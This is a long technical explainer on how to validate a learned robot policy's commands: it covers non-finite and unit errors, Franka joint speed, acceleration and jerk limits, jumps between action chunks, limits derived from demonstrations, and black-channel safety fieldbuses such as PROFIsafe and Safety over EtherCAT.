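As written, the two range comparisons already reject NaN. The explicit `isfinite` makes the intention clear and still rejects NaN if somebody later rearranges the condition. The common option `-ffast-math` lets a C or C++ compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur, so it may remove the `isfinite` test.

Clamping, which replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit, can be worse than doing nothing. In C++, if `x` is NaN (not a number), `std::max(x, lower)` returns NaN, but `std::max(lower, x)` returns the lower limit. The second form turns NaN into a valid command to drive the joint to its lower limit, and no later check can tell that the original value was invalid. The order of checks therefore matters. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, part of the documentation for a robot-learning project, puts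 the test for type, shape and finite values before range clamping, step limits and rate limits.

### Testing again after filters and inverse kinematics

Finite inputs can still produce NaN later in the computation. For example, a filter might estimate joint velocity by dividing the change in position by the time between two messages. If the network delivers a message twice, both the change and the time are zero, and the result is NaN.

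Filters with memory can also retain a bad value. A common smoothing filter computes

$$y_k = \alpha x_k + (1-\alpha)\,y_{k-1}$$

where $x_k$ is the new setpoint, $y_k$ is the smoothed one and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new value. If a single NaN gets in, every later output is NaN until the program resets the filter. Even $\alpha = 1$, which should turn smoothing off, doesn't help, because zero times NaN is NaN. The program therefore needs a test before the filter, to protect its memory, and another after it.

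Inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a tool pose into joint angles, is another source. For a simple arm with two 0.4-metre links, the elbow angle $\theta$ for a target at distance $r$ from the shoulder follows from

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r^2 - 0.4^2 - 0.4^2}{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}$$

A target at 0.81 metres is a centimetre out of reach, but a workspace limit of 0.85 metres would allow it. The formula then gives a cosine of 1.05, which no angle has, so a typical arccosine function returns NaN.

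MoveIt Pro, PickNik's commercial software for planning and controlling robot motion, checks for non-finite values at each of these stages. PickNik announced the checks for its motion controllers in *9.4.0* (2026), its release notes of 24 June. The velocity force controller, which accepts tool velocities, checks the incoming velocity and force command, the force sensor's reading, the measured joint state and, after inverse kinematics, the final command to the hardware. A similar controller accepts streamed joint velocities, and PickNik's *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro* lists learned policies among that controller's typical uses. If either controller finds a non-finite value, it brakes the robot along a deceleration profile, or does not start if the robot is idle. It also logs the value and the joint or component affected, which helps a developer tell a bad policy output from a failed sensor.

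PickNik announced the feature without publishing test results, and describes MoveIt Pro as "not a safety-rated system". All of these checks run inside the controller's real-time loop, so they stop if the loop stops. PickNik leaves it to the hardware and the surrounding system to detect a stalled loop.

### Finite numbers with the wrong meaning

A message can contain nothing but finite numbers within range and still be invalid, because the sender and receiver interpret them differently.

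Array length is the easiest property to test, but the program has to test both the number of steps and the number of values per step. A flat list of 96 numbers could be 16 steps for a six-joint arm or 12 steps for a robot that expects eight values per step. If the receiver checks only that the total divides evenly, it will accept a list meant for the other robot and send elbow angles to the wrist. A function in PickNik's *MoveIt Pro API* takes the expected number of joints when it unpacks a policy's chunk.

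Joint order is harder to check, because swapping two values doesn't change the command's length and often leaves both values within range. A program that sorts joint names alphabetically puts "elbow" before "shoulder", but the policy may have learned the order from the base outwards. The same library avoids this mismatch by looking up measured joint positions by name, which isn't possible with a bare array of numbers.

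A range check catches unit errors only when the numbers are large. Suppose a joint can turn 2.9 radians (166 degrees) either way and the policy computer sends degrees to a controller that expects radians. A command of 90 fails the check, but a command of 2, meaning 2 degrees, passes, and the controller turns the joint to 2 radians (115 degrees). Any angle within 2.9 degrees of zero also passes.

With joint offsets, a controller that mistakes degrees for radians can pass the limit check on every command. Suppose the policy is moving the bracket slowly towards the worker by turning one joint 0.04 degrees per command, 20 times a second. At a reach of 0.8 metres, the tool should move at 11 mm/s. If the controller reads each offset as 0.04 radians, the tool moves at 0.64 m/s, about 57 times as fast. Each offset is still below 0.05 radians, the limit per control tick in *Prism-GRPO*. Checking the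 joint's range wouldn't catch the error either until the arm had swung a long way.

A wrong reference frame changes the direction of a motion but not its size. A velocity of 0.1 m/s along the x-axis of the robot's base can point in a different direction from the same velocity along the x-axis of a tilted gripper. ROS messages can carry the name of a frame, but the receiver may ignore it. Until version 9.4.0, MoveIt Pro's velocity force controller accepted labelled commands but always interpreted them in its configured tool frame. PickNik has since deprecated the labelled inputs, which now trigger a warning, and added a setting for the frame.

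PickNik's *10.2.1* release notes also record a frame error in the software itself, fixed in version 9.4.5. The force controller pushed in the wrong direction if the sensor and tool frames differed by any rotation other than a half turn. That would fit the software applying the rotation backwards, since a half turn is the same in both directions. A test on a robot with its sensor mounted at a half turn would not have revealed the error.

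Normalisation errors are specific to learned policies. Many policies produce values on a standard scale, often around −1 to 1, which the client converts to joint angles. UniLabSim multiplies each output by 2.0 and adds the joint's default angle. For a joint with a default of −0.5 radians, an output of 0.3 becomes 0.1 radians. The joint goes to 0.3 radians if the client skips the conversion, and to −0.3 radians if it converts twice. All three are ordinary joint angles, so a range test can't detect either error.

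Settling these questions before the robot moves is more reliable. When PickNik's export tool packages a fine-tuned π0.5 model, it includes the normalisation statistics, joint order and camera mapping, and it rejects the model if any of these are missing or contradictory. This prevents copying mistakes, but the tool can't detect information that is consistent but wrong.

### PhyAgentOS

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) combines most of these checks in software that runs policies and AI agents on different robots. Before a task begins, its WatchdogSupervisor compares what the policy and the robot each declare about required sensors, action format, coordinate conventions and control frequency, and rejects the task if they are incompatible. During the task, components called action bridges convert units and frames and put the joints in the right order.

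A component called SafetyGuard then examines each action or chunk in the robot's own format. It checks the data type and dimensions, rejects NaN and infinity, and applies limits on position, speed and acceleration. It also checks how long a command lasts and how often commands arrive. Depending on the fault, it rejects the command, halts the robot, or adjusts the value if the configuration allows it. Each intervention gets a code in the task's record, so a developer can tell it from an ordinary failure.

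The WatchdogSupervisor monitors heartbeats from the policy service, the program running the task and the robot-side software. It cancels the task if a heartbeat goes missing, and it limits how long an outstanding chunk may remain in use. These measures would handle a crashed policy, but neither component's listed checks include the age of the camera image. A policy with a frozen camera could therefore keep sending heartbeats and well-formed chunks indefinitely.

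The published evidence for the safety functions is thin. Liu and colleagues describe three tests on real robots. They injected incompatible configurations to see whether the supervisor rejected them, injected chunks that broke workspace or speed limits, and measured the delay of an emergency stop. They give no figures for these tests and don't describe injecting NaN values. It is also unclear which robots they used, because they call the Franka Research 3 the main arm for the real-robot work, but their hardware table lists it as untested and supported only in simulation. Both the text and the table list the AgileX PIPER arm as tested.

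Liu and colleagues do not claim a performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL) for SafetyGuard or the WatchdogSupervisor. They treat the robot's own joint limits, collision detection and emergency stop as the final authority.

A developer can run the missing tests without much equipment. UniLabSim recommends testing the checks before connecting them to the policy and motors, by injecting a NaN, sending an out-of-range target and cutting off the policy's output. The same set-up could be used to replay one camera image for a minute, delay a chunk by two seconds, swap two joints and send small angles in degrees instead of radians. The checks would probably miss the last two faults, so it is safer to test for them before the arm is holding a piece of steel.

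## What do limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk catch?

A joint target of −1.8 radians can be finite, recent and within the joint's range, but still dangerous if the previous target was −1.0. To catch such a jump, a checker has to compare each setpoint with the ones before it. It calculates how fast the commanded position changes (velocity, whose size is the speed), how fast the velocity changes (acceleration) and how fast the acceleration changes (jerk). A motion that starts or stops abruptly has high jerk.

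If $q_k$ is the latest commanded position of a joint and $T$ is the time between setpoints, the checker can estimate all three by finite differences:

$$v_k = \frac{q_k - q_{k-1}}{T}, \qquad a_k = \frac{v_k - v_{k-1}}{T}, \qquad j_k = \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{T}$$

Franka Robotics applies these formulas, with $T$ fixed at 1 millisecond, to the positions that a client sends through the Franka Control Interface. Its *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the limits for the Franka Research 3 (FR3). A command that breaks a limit aborts the motion.

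| Quantity | Each joint | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.62 to 5.26 rad/s, depending on the joint | 3 m/s |
| Acceleration | 10 rad/s² | 9 m/s² |
| Jerk | 5,000 rad/s³ | 4,500 m/s³ |

The limits that apply depend on the type of command. Joint positions have to meet the joint limits, and tool poses have to meet the tool limits and most of the joint limits. For torque commands, the specification limits only the rate at which the torque changes, to 1,000 newton-metres per second. *Tune to Learn* caps this rate slightly lower, at 990. A client that converts the policy's positions into torques on its own PC therefore has to check the commanded speed, acceleration and jerk itself.

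### Less speed near the end of the range

A joint needs room to brake before it reaches the end of its range, so the FR3's speed limit falls as the joint gets close. For motion towards the upper end, the limit at position $q$ is

$$v_{lim}(q) = \min\Big(v_{max},\ \max\big(0,\ -v_{off} + \sqrt{\max(0,\ 2\,a_{dec}\,(q_{max} - q))}\big)\Big)$$

The square root is the speed from which a joint braking at $a_{dec}$ would stop exactly at $q_{max}$, and $v_{off}$ subtracts a margin. For joint 1, $v_{max}$ is 2.62 rad/s, $v_{off}$ is 0.6599 rad/s, $a_{dec}$ is 6 rad/s² and $q_{max}$ is 2.9007 radians. At 2.5 radians the limit is

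$$-0.6599 + \sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 0.4007} = -0.660 + 2.193 \approx 1.53\ \text{rad/s}$$

The outward speed limit is 2.62 rad/s up to about 2.00 radians, then falls to zero at about 2.86 radians. A joint at 2.5 radians may still move back towards the middle at full speed. A checker with a fixed limit of 2.62 rad/s would accept a command to move outwards from 2.5 radians at 2 rad/s, but the robot would reject it.

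Most motion planners can handle only fixed limits, according to Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications*, so the company also suggests a set of these. For joint 1, the suggested speed limit is 2 rad/s within 2.3476 radians of zero, but the position-dependent formula gives only 1.92 rad/s at the edge of that range. To keep the checker consistent with the robot, a developer can use the functions in Franka's library that return the limits for a given position.

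### Small errors and long intervals

Each division by $T$ magnifies errors in the setpoints. If one setpoint is off by $\varepsilon$, the velocity is off by $\varepsilon/T$, the acceleration by $\varepsilon/T^2$ and the jerk by $\varepsilon/T^3$. With $T$ at 1 millisecond, the jerk error is a billion times $\varepsilon$. *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive* (2026), which covers an earlier Franka arm, calculates that an error of a few microradians is enough to reach the jerk limit. In a test, adding random noise of about one microradian to a valid trajectory triggered violations.

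An error of 5 microradians in a commanded joint angle is enough to make the FR3 abort a motion. At a reach of 0.8 metres, that error moves the tool by 0.004 millimetres. A client that rounds joint angles to four decimal places can introduce errors ten times as large, and the robot would then abort a good motion.

The interval between setpoints also determines which limit matters most. The table shows the largest first step that joint 1 could take from rest under each limit alone.

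| Time between setpoints | Speed limit | Acceleration limit | Jerk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.00262 rad | 0.00001 rad | 0.000005 rad |
| 20 ms | 0.052 rad | 0.004 rad | 0.04 rad |
| 50 ms | 0.131 rad | 0.025 rad | 0.625 rad |

When commands are 1 millisecond apart, the jerk limit is the strictest, but at 20 milliseconds it allows a step ten times as large as the acceleration limit does. At intervals of 4 milliseconds or more, any commands that pass the acceleration test also pass the jerk test. Two successive accelerations within ±10 rad/s² differ by at most 20 rad/s², and dividing that by 0.004 seconds gives 5,000 rad/s³, which is the jerk limit. A developer who checks a 50 Hz policy's raw output against these limits can therefore leave out the jerk test.

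A limit on movement per control step is a speed limit that changes with the control rate. The limit of 0.05 radians per step in *Prism-GRPO* would be 1 rad/s at 20 steps per second and 2.5 rad/s at 50.

Irregular timing can produce violations even when the positions are correct. Suppose a joint moves at a steady 1 rad/s and receives a setpoint every 20 milliseconds, but one message arrives 10 milliseconds late. A checker that divides each change in position by the time between arrivals calculates 0.67 rad/s and then 2 rad/s, which implies an acceleration of 133 rad/s². Dividing by the intended interval avoids this, as long as the client plays the setpoints at that interval. Lost packets cause similar problems on a Franka arm, so Franka Robotics advises developers to check the network as well as their code after a discontinuity error.

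### Why new chunks cause jumps

A policy often has several good ways to do something. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is following a chunk over the top of an obstacle when the policy produces a new chunk that goes underneath. Either path is fine on its own, but inference takes seven control steps in this example, and the arm has already begun to rise by the time the new chunk is ready. If the client switches to the new chunk immediately, the next setpoint is on the lower path, some distance from the arm.

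*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that jumps between chunks occur even when the robot finishes each chunk and pauses for inference, although they are worse when inference and motion overlap. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes another cause. The real arm doesn't follow its commands exactly, so the first action of a new chunk is typically further from the tool's current position than each later action is from the one before it.

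*Toward Real-Time VLAs* measured these jumps on two Piper arms folding T-shirts. With simple switching between chunks, the target for one joint jumped from about −1.0 to −1.8 radians between commands a thirtieth of a second apart. Finite differences give a speed of about 25 rad/s and an acceleration of about 744 rad/s². Five methods for connecting chunks better reduced the highest acceleration in a representative trial to between 25.6 and 393 rad/s². Even the lowest figure is more than twice the FR3's joint acceleration limit. The Piper is a different arm, so these results don't predict how often an FR3 would stop, but they suggest that raw policy output needs smoothing before it goes to such an interface.

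*Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact* (2026) measures "action jerk" as the size of $a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. If the actions are joint positions, this is an acceleration multiplied by $T^2$, where $T$ is the time between steps, so a developer can't compare it with a jerk limit in rad/s³.

Clients usually smooth out the jumps between chunks. The client in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, for example, fits a smooth curve from the last executed action through the next few predicted ones, then samples it 50 times a second. This protects the motors but hides the disagreement between the two chunks. Averaging the chunks can be worse. If one path goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, their average may lead straight into the obstacle and still be smooth enough to pass every limit. It is therefore useful to check both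 the raw chunks, to find disagreements, and the smoothed setpoints that the robot will receive.

A disagreement between chunks doesn't necessarily mean the task will fail. In the T-shirt experiment, simple switching had the highest peak acceleration and succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, while a method with less than a tenth of that peak succeeded in 18.

### Faults that break the limits

Corrupted values are the easiest fault to catch. If an error changes a joint target from 0.5 to 0.6 radians for a single 1-millisecond cycle, the apparent speed is 100 rad/s, which a speed limit would reject. A range check would accept the target because 0.6 radians is a normal joint angle.

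The same comparison is useful at the start of a motion. If the first commanded position is too far from the arm's actual position, the Franka controller reports an invalid start pose and doesn't move the arm. This can happen when somebody has moved the arm by hand since the last run, or when the client replays a chunk from before a stop. The comparison can also reveal some errors in meaning that pass a range check. If a client swaps two joints or converts the policy's output twice, the first absolute target will usually be far from the arm's current position. The comparison won't help if the policy sends offsets, or if the client first moves the arm smoothly to whatever target it receives.

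Limits also catch fast oscillation. For a joint swinging back and forth $f$ times a second with amplitude $A$, the peak acceleration is

$$a_{peak} = (2\pi f)^2 A$$

An oscillation at 5 Hz reaches an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² when it swings 0.010 radians either way, which is about 8 millimetres at the tool for a reach of 0.8 metres. At 1 Hz, the swing can grow to 0.25 radians either way, or 20 centimetres at the tool, before it reaches the same limit. When Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to a client that averages overlapping chunks on a two-armed robot, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

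Excessive speed can be a sign of a fault much further upstream, such as in a camera, but some such faults don't cause it. In simulations by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 exceeded a joint-speed limit in 85.3% of episodes when the camera viewing the scene froze at the start. When they replaced that camera's image with a black one, π0.5 never exceeded the limit but still failed 76.7% of the episodes.

A fault can also take time to push the arm past a limit. In a test with GR00T, the wrist camera was frozen after the gripper had closed. The arm exceeded a speed limit in 26.7% of episodes, but it did so within the first 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, in only 3.3% of them. The arm could reach a worker's hand in that time without moving fast.

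### A smooth blow

A command can meet every limit in Franka's table and still injure someone. The jerk limit sounds strict, but at 4,500 m/s³ the tool's acceleration can rise from zero to the full 9 m/s² in

$$t = \frac{9}{4{,}500} = 0.002\ \text{s}$$

From then on, only the acceleration limit holds the tool back. To reach 1 m/s, it needs

$$t = \frac{v}{a} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11\ \text{s}, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1}{18} \approx 0.056\ \text{m}$$

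Allowing for a gradual rise and fall in acceleration adds about 2 milliseconds and 1 millimetre. If the worker's hand is 10 centimetres from the steel bracket, the bracket can hit it at about 1.3 m/s. The setpoints would form a smooth curve, indistinguishable from that of a fast but harmless movement across an empty bench.

These limits describe motion that the arm can follow, which has little to do with what a hand can withstand. Laboratories often choose lower limits, but a moderate reduction makes little difference to this kind of accident. *$\mathcal{C}^\infty$ Smooth Trajectory Planning with Application to Soft Robots* (2026) compares methods for generating smooth motion on an FR3, with every joint limited to 1.3 rad/s, 8 rad/s² and 1,000 rad/s³. Under those limits, a single joint with the tool 0.8 metres away could still accelerate the tool to 1 m/s within about 0.16 seconds and 82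 millimetres of travel.

Position limits have a similar weakness in the handover. A developer can confine the tool to a box, which would keep the bracket away from the worker's face. But the box has to include the place where the worker takes the bracket, so it also includes the worker's hands. The slow press into a forearm and the early release of the bracket would then both stay within all four limits.

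### Limits taken from demonstrations

A developer can set much tighter limits for one task. Many policies learn from recordings of a person operating the robot, which show the positions and speeds the task normally needs. If the tool never exceeded 0.25 m/s in the recorded handovers, a limit slightly above that would stop the smooth blow early. It would also catch the earlier mix-up of degrees and radians, which moved the tool at 0.64 m/s, well within the FR3's own speed limits.

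In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested such limits in simulation. Each joint's speed limit was the 99th percentile of the changes between consecutive actions in the demonstrations, and the program clipped any larger change. Gupta ran three policies on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and passing a cube between two arms, and compared their success with and without the limits.

| Policy and task | Episodes per condition | Success without limits | Success with limits |
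|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, block | 200 | 58% | 57% |
| VQ-BeT, block | 200 | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| ACT, cube | 50 | 62% | 56% |

Gupta concludes that the limits caused no significant loss. That is fair for the block task, but 50 episodes are too few to establish it for the cube, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 25 percentage points worse to 13 points better. The limits also didn't improve success with any of the three policies, so clipping unusually fast actions didn't rescue failing episodes.

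Speed violations were also weak predictors of which episodes would fail. Gupta measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. Counting speed violations scored 0.69 for VQ-BeT, 0.52 for ACT and 0.41 for Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident movements. Jerk predicted failure well for VQ-BeT (0.88), which chooses its actions from a fixed set of learned codes and tends to fail with jerky motion. It was worse than guessing for Diffusion Policy (0.41), whose failures were smooth.

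A 99th-percentile limit would be too strict as a trigger for stopping the robot, because 1% of the demonstrated changes for each joint exceed it. The cube task involves 14 joints, so if they moved independently, about 13% of the steps in a good demonstration would contain a violation. Joints move together, so the true share is probably lower, but the robot would still stop often. Limits set by hand can also be too strict. Gupta found that a common choice of 0.05 for the largest change per step clipped a significant fraction of the demonstrators' actions.

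Demonstrations also don't show everything that a policy can do safely. People often record them slowly, and the policy learns that slow pace. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) changed the speed of trained policies by adjusting their action chunks. On four real tasks, the robot ran at between 0.38 and 1.97 times its original speed and succeeded in 94.0% of trials on average, compared with 93.8% at the original speed. A limit set just above the demonstrated speed would have stopped many of the faster runs, although nothing was wrong with them.

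Recoveries are a more serious problem, because they are unusual movements that the robot needs. If the bracket slips in the gripper, for example, a good policy may pull back, turn the wrist and try again. If the demonstrations contain only handovers that went well, this movement may fall outside the demonstrated range, and the limit will stop the robot while it is correcting a mistake. *RaC* (2025), which trains policies on human recoveries and corrections, found that success rose roughly in line with the average number of recovery movements the policies made. This suggests that blocking recoveries would make the robot succeed less often, though it doesn't show how many recoveries a given limit would block.

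Limiting jerk can also make a robot follow its intended path less accurately. *JitterVLA* (2026) replayed recorded movements through a simulated robot. Limiting jerk reduced its average from 615 to 23.5 m/s³ but increased the path error from 9.9 to 14.8 centimetres. The paper warns that these figures don't predict the behaviour of real hardware. Still, a handover has little room for an extra 5 centimetres of error. Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* recommends a simple cap on each movement for a first session with its arms, but notes that the cap can make the motion less smooth.

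Developers can reduce false stops by deliberately recording recoveries and including them when they set the limits. They can also use different limits for different phases of the task. Hu and colleagues note that people slow down and hesitate when they grasp or place an object and move faster in between. A single limit for the whole handover has to allow for the fast movement across the bench, so it is looser than necessary when the bracket is next to the worker's hand. A separate limit for the last 20 centimetres could be much lower.

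That limit could also depend on direction, as Franka's does near the end of a joint's range, so that the arm can move away from the worker faster than toward them. But the checker would need a reliable way to determine the phase of the task and the worker's position. If it gets either from the policy, a policy that mistakes a forearm for an open palm could also cause the checker to apply the wrong limit.

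## What does a black-channel safety fieldbus protect?

A safety-rated laser scanner can detect a nearby worker without relying on the policy. But if its signal is lost or corrupted before it reaches the robot, the arm may keep moving at full speed beside the worker. Machine builders used to guard against this with dedicated wires and relays. Many now send safety signals over a fieldbus, the industrial network that already connects a machine's controllers, sensors and drives.

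The standard IEC 61784-3, published as IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), defines a black channel as a communication system with at least one element that nobody has shown to meet IEC 61508. Its designers assume that anything in the network may fail, and they put all the error detection into safety software at the two ends. This is the usual alternative to certifying the whole network as a "white channel". Verhappen's *The Hidden Safety Network* explains that a white channel needs a safety approval for every component, including repeaters, switches and routers.

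The sender's safety software adds check data to each message. The receiver's safety software tests the message before passing the contents on. Neither relies on the network's own error detection, so the network can use ordinary cables and switches.

### Eight transmission errors

IEC 61784-3 lists eight ways a message can go wrong. The OPC Foundation matches each one to the measures that detect it in OPC UA Safety, a black-channel protocol that runs over the industrial data-exchange standard OPC UA. The examples in the table are messages from a scanner to a robot.

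| Error | Example | Measures that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A flipped bit turns "stop" into "run" | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A switch sends an old "run" again | Sequence number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | An earlier "run" arrives after "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Sequence number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | "Stop" arrives a second late | Timeout |
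| Insertion | An extra message appears in the stream | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Sequence number, sender ID, checksum |
| Wrong address | The robot receives a message meant for its neighbour | Sender ID |

The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a number that the sender calculates from the bits of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Protocols differ slightly in which errors each measure catches. In Verhappen's table for this kind of protocol, for example, the identifier shared by sender and receiver also helps to catch insertions.

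### One PROFIsafe exchange

PROFIsafe is the safety protocol for the PROFIBUS and PROFINET networks. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how it works. Suppose a scanner is connected to a safety PLC, a programmable safety controller outside the robot, and the PLC sends messages to the arm. One exchange has five steps:

1. The PLC fills in the data, such as one bit for a stop and another for the choice of speed limits, and adds a control byte.
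2. It moves on to the next monitoring number, which older versions call the consecutive number. It then calculates a 32-bit CRC that covers this number as well as the message.
3. It sends the data, the control byte and the CRC as the payload of an ordinary PROFINET message. It doesn't send the monitoring number.
4. The robot calculates the CRC using its own copy of the monitoring number. If the two results match, it accepts the data and restarts its watchdog.
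5. The robot returns its own data and a status byte, with a CRC that also covers the monitoring number. This acknowledges the message, and the PLC checks the reply in the same way.

Both ends generate the monitoring numbers with the same pseudorandom method, and the control and status bytes keep the two ends synchronized. The codename (also called the F-Address) determines where the sequence starts and is unique to each connection in the network. A message from the wrong PLC uses a different number sequence, so it fails the CRC test even if every bit arrives intact.

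PROFIsafe numbers messages with 32 bits because some switches store them. A single bit that alternates between 0 and 1 would almost be enough, but a stored message from two cycles ago would have the same bit as the current one.

The watchdog's timeout, F_WD_Time, is set in milliseconds. Only a valid message with a new monitoring number restarts the timer, so it is stricter than an ordinary command watchdog that any packet can reset. If the timer expires, the robot goes to a safe state. After a communication error, the PLC's safety software also replaces the real values with fail-safe ones, normally all zeros. A person usually has to acknowledge the error before normal operation resumes.

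Signals also have to last long enough to be transmitted. PROFIsafe requires a device to hold a demand for a safety reaction for at least two monitoring numbers. Otherwise, a hand that crosses a light curtain quickly might trigger it and leave between two messages.

The timeout affects how far away the light curtain has to be. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International calculates the response time by adding up the worst-case delays of the sensor, both network transfers, the PLC and the output device. It then adds the largest difference between any one part's watchdog time and its worst-case delay, in case that part fails at the critical moment. Suppose the delays add up to 90 milliseconds and the largest difference is 40. At the 2 m/s that the organisation assumes for a hand, the minimum distance is

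$$s = 2\ \text{m/s} \times (0.09 + 0.04)\ \text{s} = 0.26\ \text{m}$$

If an engineer lengthens that part's watchdog by 100 milliseconds to avoid false stops, the curtain has to be 20 centimetres farther away. The arm's braking time adds more distance, unless the output device's figure already includes it.

### How Safety over EtherCAT differs

Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE) also uses a sequence number, a watchdog, an identifier and a CRC. The EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) describes a cycle in which a master, such as a safety PLC, sends a frame and starts a timer. The slave replies only to a valid frame, and the master sends the next frame only after a valid reply. Each device monitors how long the other takes.

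Every FSoE frame contains the connection's identifier and a 2-byte CRC for every 2 bytes of safety data, whereas PROFIsafe uses one CRC for the whole message. With 12 bytes of data, an FSoE frame takes 27 bytes and a PROFIsafe message takes 17. In return, the FSoE protocol sets no limit on the amount of data, while PROFIsafe allows at most 123 bytes.

The two protocols also recover from errors differently. When an FSoE watchdog expires or a CRC check fails, the devices return to a reset state and have to set up the connection again. The outputs stay in their safe state until the connection is set up. *Black-channel approach to functional safety*, by Robert Trask of the EtherCAT Technology Group in Control Engineering, gives 100 milliseconds as a typical watchdog time.

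FSoE places no restrictions on the network underneath. PROFIsafe has a few, such as a limit of fewer than 100 switches in a row. Both protocols allow for a network that corrupts one bit in 100. At that rate, only about a quarter of 17-byte messages would arrive intact, so the machine would hardly run, but it should stop safely.

### Residual error rate and the SIL budget

No checksum catches everything. A 32-bit CRC has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a completely scrambled message has roughly a 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of containing the right one by accident. The residual error rate is the rate at which errors get past all the protocol's checks:

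$$\text{residual error rate} = \text{errors per hour} \times \text{probability that an error goes undetected}$$

The OPC Foundation sets the second factor at no more than 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for OPC UA Safety. This figure comes from evaluating the CRC numerically for every message length the protocol allows and every relevant bit error rate. This was necessary because the same CRC is several orders of magnitude worse at some other lengths.

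The receiver limits the first factor by switching to fail-safe values if it detects two errors within a set interval. It keeps those values until a person acknowledges the fault. OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* gives the resulting rates for three intervals. The last column compares each rate with the highest PFH (dangerous failures per hour) that the safety integrity level (SIL) allows.

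| Minimum interval between errors | Errors per hour | Residual error rate per hour | Suitable up to | Share of the SIL's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 0.4% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 0.4% |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 0.4% |

The share matters because the link is only one part of a safety function. Engineers add up the contributions:

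$$PFH_{total} = PFH_{sensor} + PFH_{logic} + PFH_{actuator} + PFH_{link}$$

According to the EtherCAT Technology Group, IEC 61784-3 strongly recommends that the link account for no more than 1% of the total allowed rate of dangerous failures. For SIL 3, the total is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for the link, or one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. PROFIsafe and FSoE both stay below the link's limit.

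On a real robot, the link usually contributes little to the total probability of dangerous failure per hour. Suppose the scanner and the safety PLC contribute 10⁻⁸ each, the link 10⁻⁹, and a Universal Robots arm its stated maximum of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the link accounts for half a percent of it. This total is within SIL 2, and even a perfect link wouldn't raise the system to SIL 3, because the robot's own figure is above the SIL 3 limit.

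### A valid checksum on a wrong setpoint

The residual error rate covers only what happens between the two pieces of safety software. When the checks pass, the receiver can rely on the message being unaltered, on time and from the right sender. The checks don't test whether the sender should have sent it. None of the eight errors in IEC 61784-3 is a value that was already wrong before transmission.

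PROFIsafe protects against transmission errors but not against errors inside the devices, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International. For the same reason, IEC warns that adding a safety protocol to a device is not enough to make it a safety device.

Suppose the policy mistakes the worker's forearm for an open palm and sets the robot's elbow target to 0.6 radians, when 0.5 would have stopped short of the arm. If the policy computer put this setpoint in a safety frame, it would calculate the CRC from 0.6. The frame would make it extremely unlikely that the robot received any other value, but the robot would calculate the same CRC, accept the message and move the bracket into the forearm.

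A link that starts at the policy computer would not qualify for the safety rating. The OPC Foundation requires the error detection to run in devices that are designed to IEC 61508 and meet the target SIL, and an ordinary PC with a graphics card does not meet that requirement. A developer could send the setpoint through a safety PLC first, and the link from the PLC to the robot would be properly rated, but the PLC would only be forwarding a number from an unrated source.

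The link contributes little to the total rate of dangerous failures. A robot that makes 100 mistakes a day, as in the earlier example, makes about four an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, that would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or some 4,000 times the link's allowance at SIL 3. Sending the setpoints over a safety link would remove some transmission errors, but it wouldn't change the rate of dangerous mistakes.

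### Stops and limits on one link, setpoints on the other

Robot manufacturers usually keep safety signals separate from motion commands. With Universal Robots' PROFIsafe interface, a safety PLC sends signals to the arm to trigger safeguard stops and resets, and to select manual or automatic mode and normal or reduced safety limits. The policy's setpoints reach the arm through an ordinary interface such as RTDE.

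A 0 in these signals selects the reduced limits and a 1 selects the normal ones. If communication fails, PROFIsafe substitutes fail-safe values of all zeros, which select the reduced limits.

Universal Robots guarantees that the arm will be within the reduced limits less than 0.5 seconds after the signal, and an arm that continues to violate them loses power in a category 0 stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers up to a metre in that half second, so the scanner's warning zone has to start at least a metre, plus an allowance for scanner and network delays, before the point where the worker needs the reduced limits.

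Motor drives with built-in safety functions use the same division. A safety PLC can use PROFIsafe to activate functions such as safely limited speed or safe direction. The ordinary part of the drive keeps following its setpoints while the safety part monitors the motion and usually cuts power only if something fails. The policy can command any motion within the range set by the safety message.

Ordinary and safety messages can share a cable. An EtherCAT frame can hold ordinary setpoints next to an FSoE frame, and an ordinary PLC can route the safety data without being safety-rated itself. However, if the policy's camera images overload the shared network and delay the safety messages beyond the watchdog time, the robot makes a false stop.

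### Four faults in the handover

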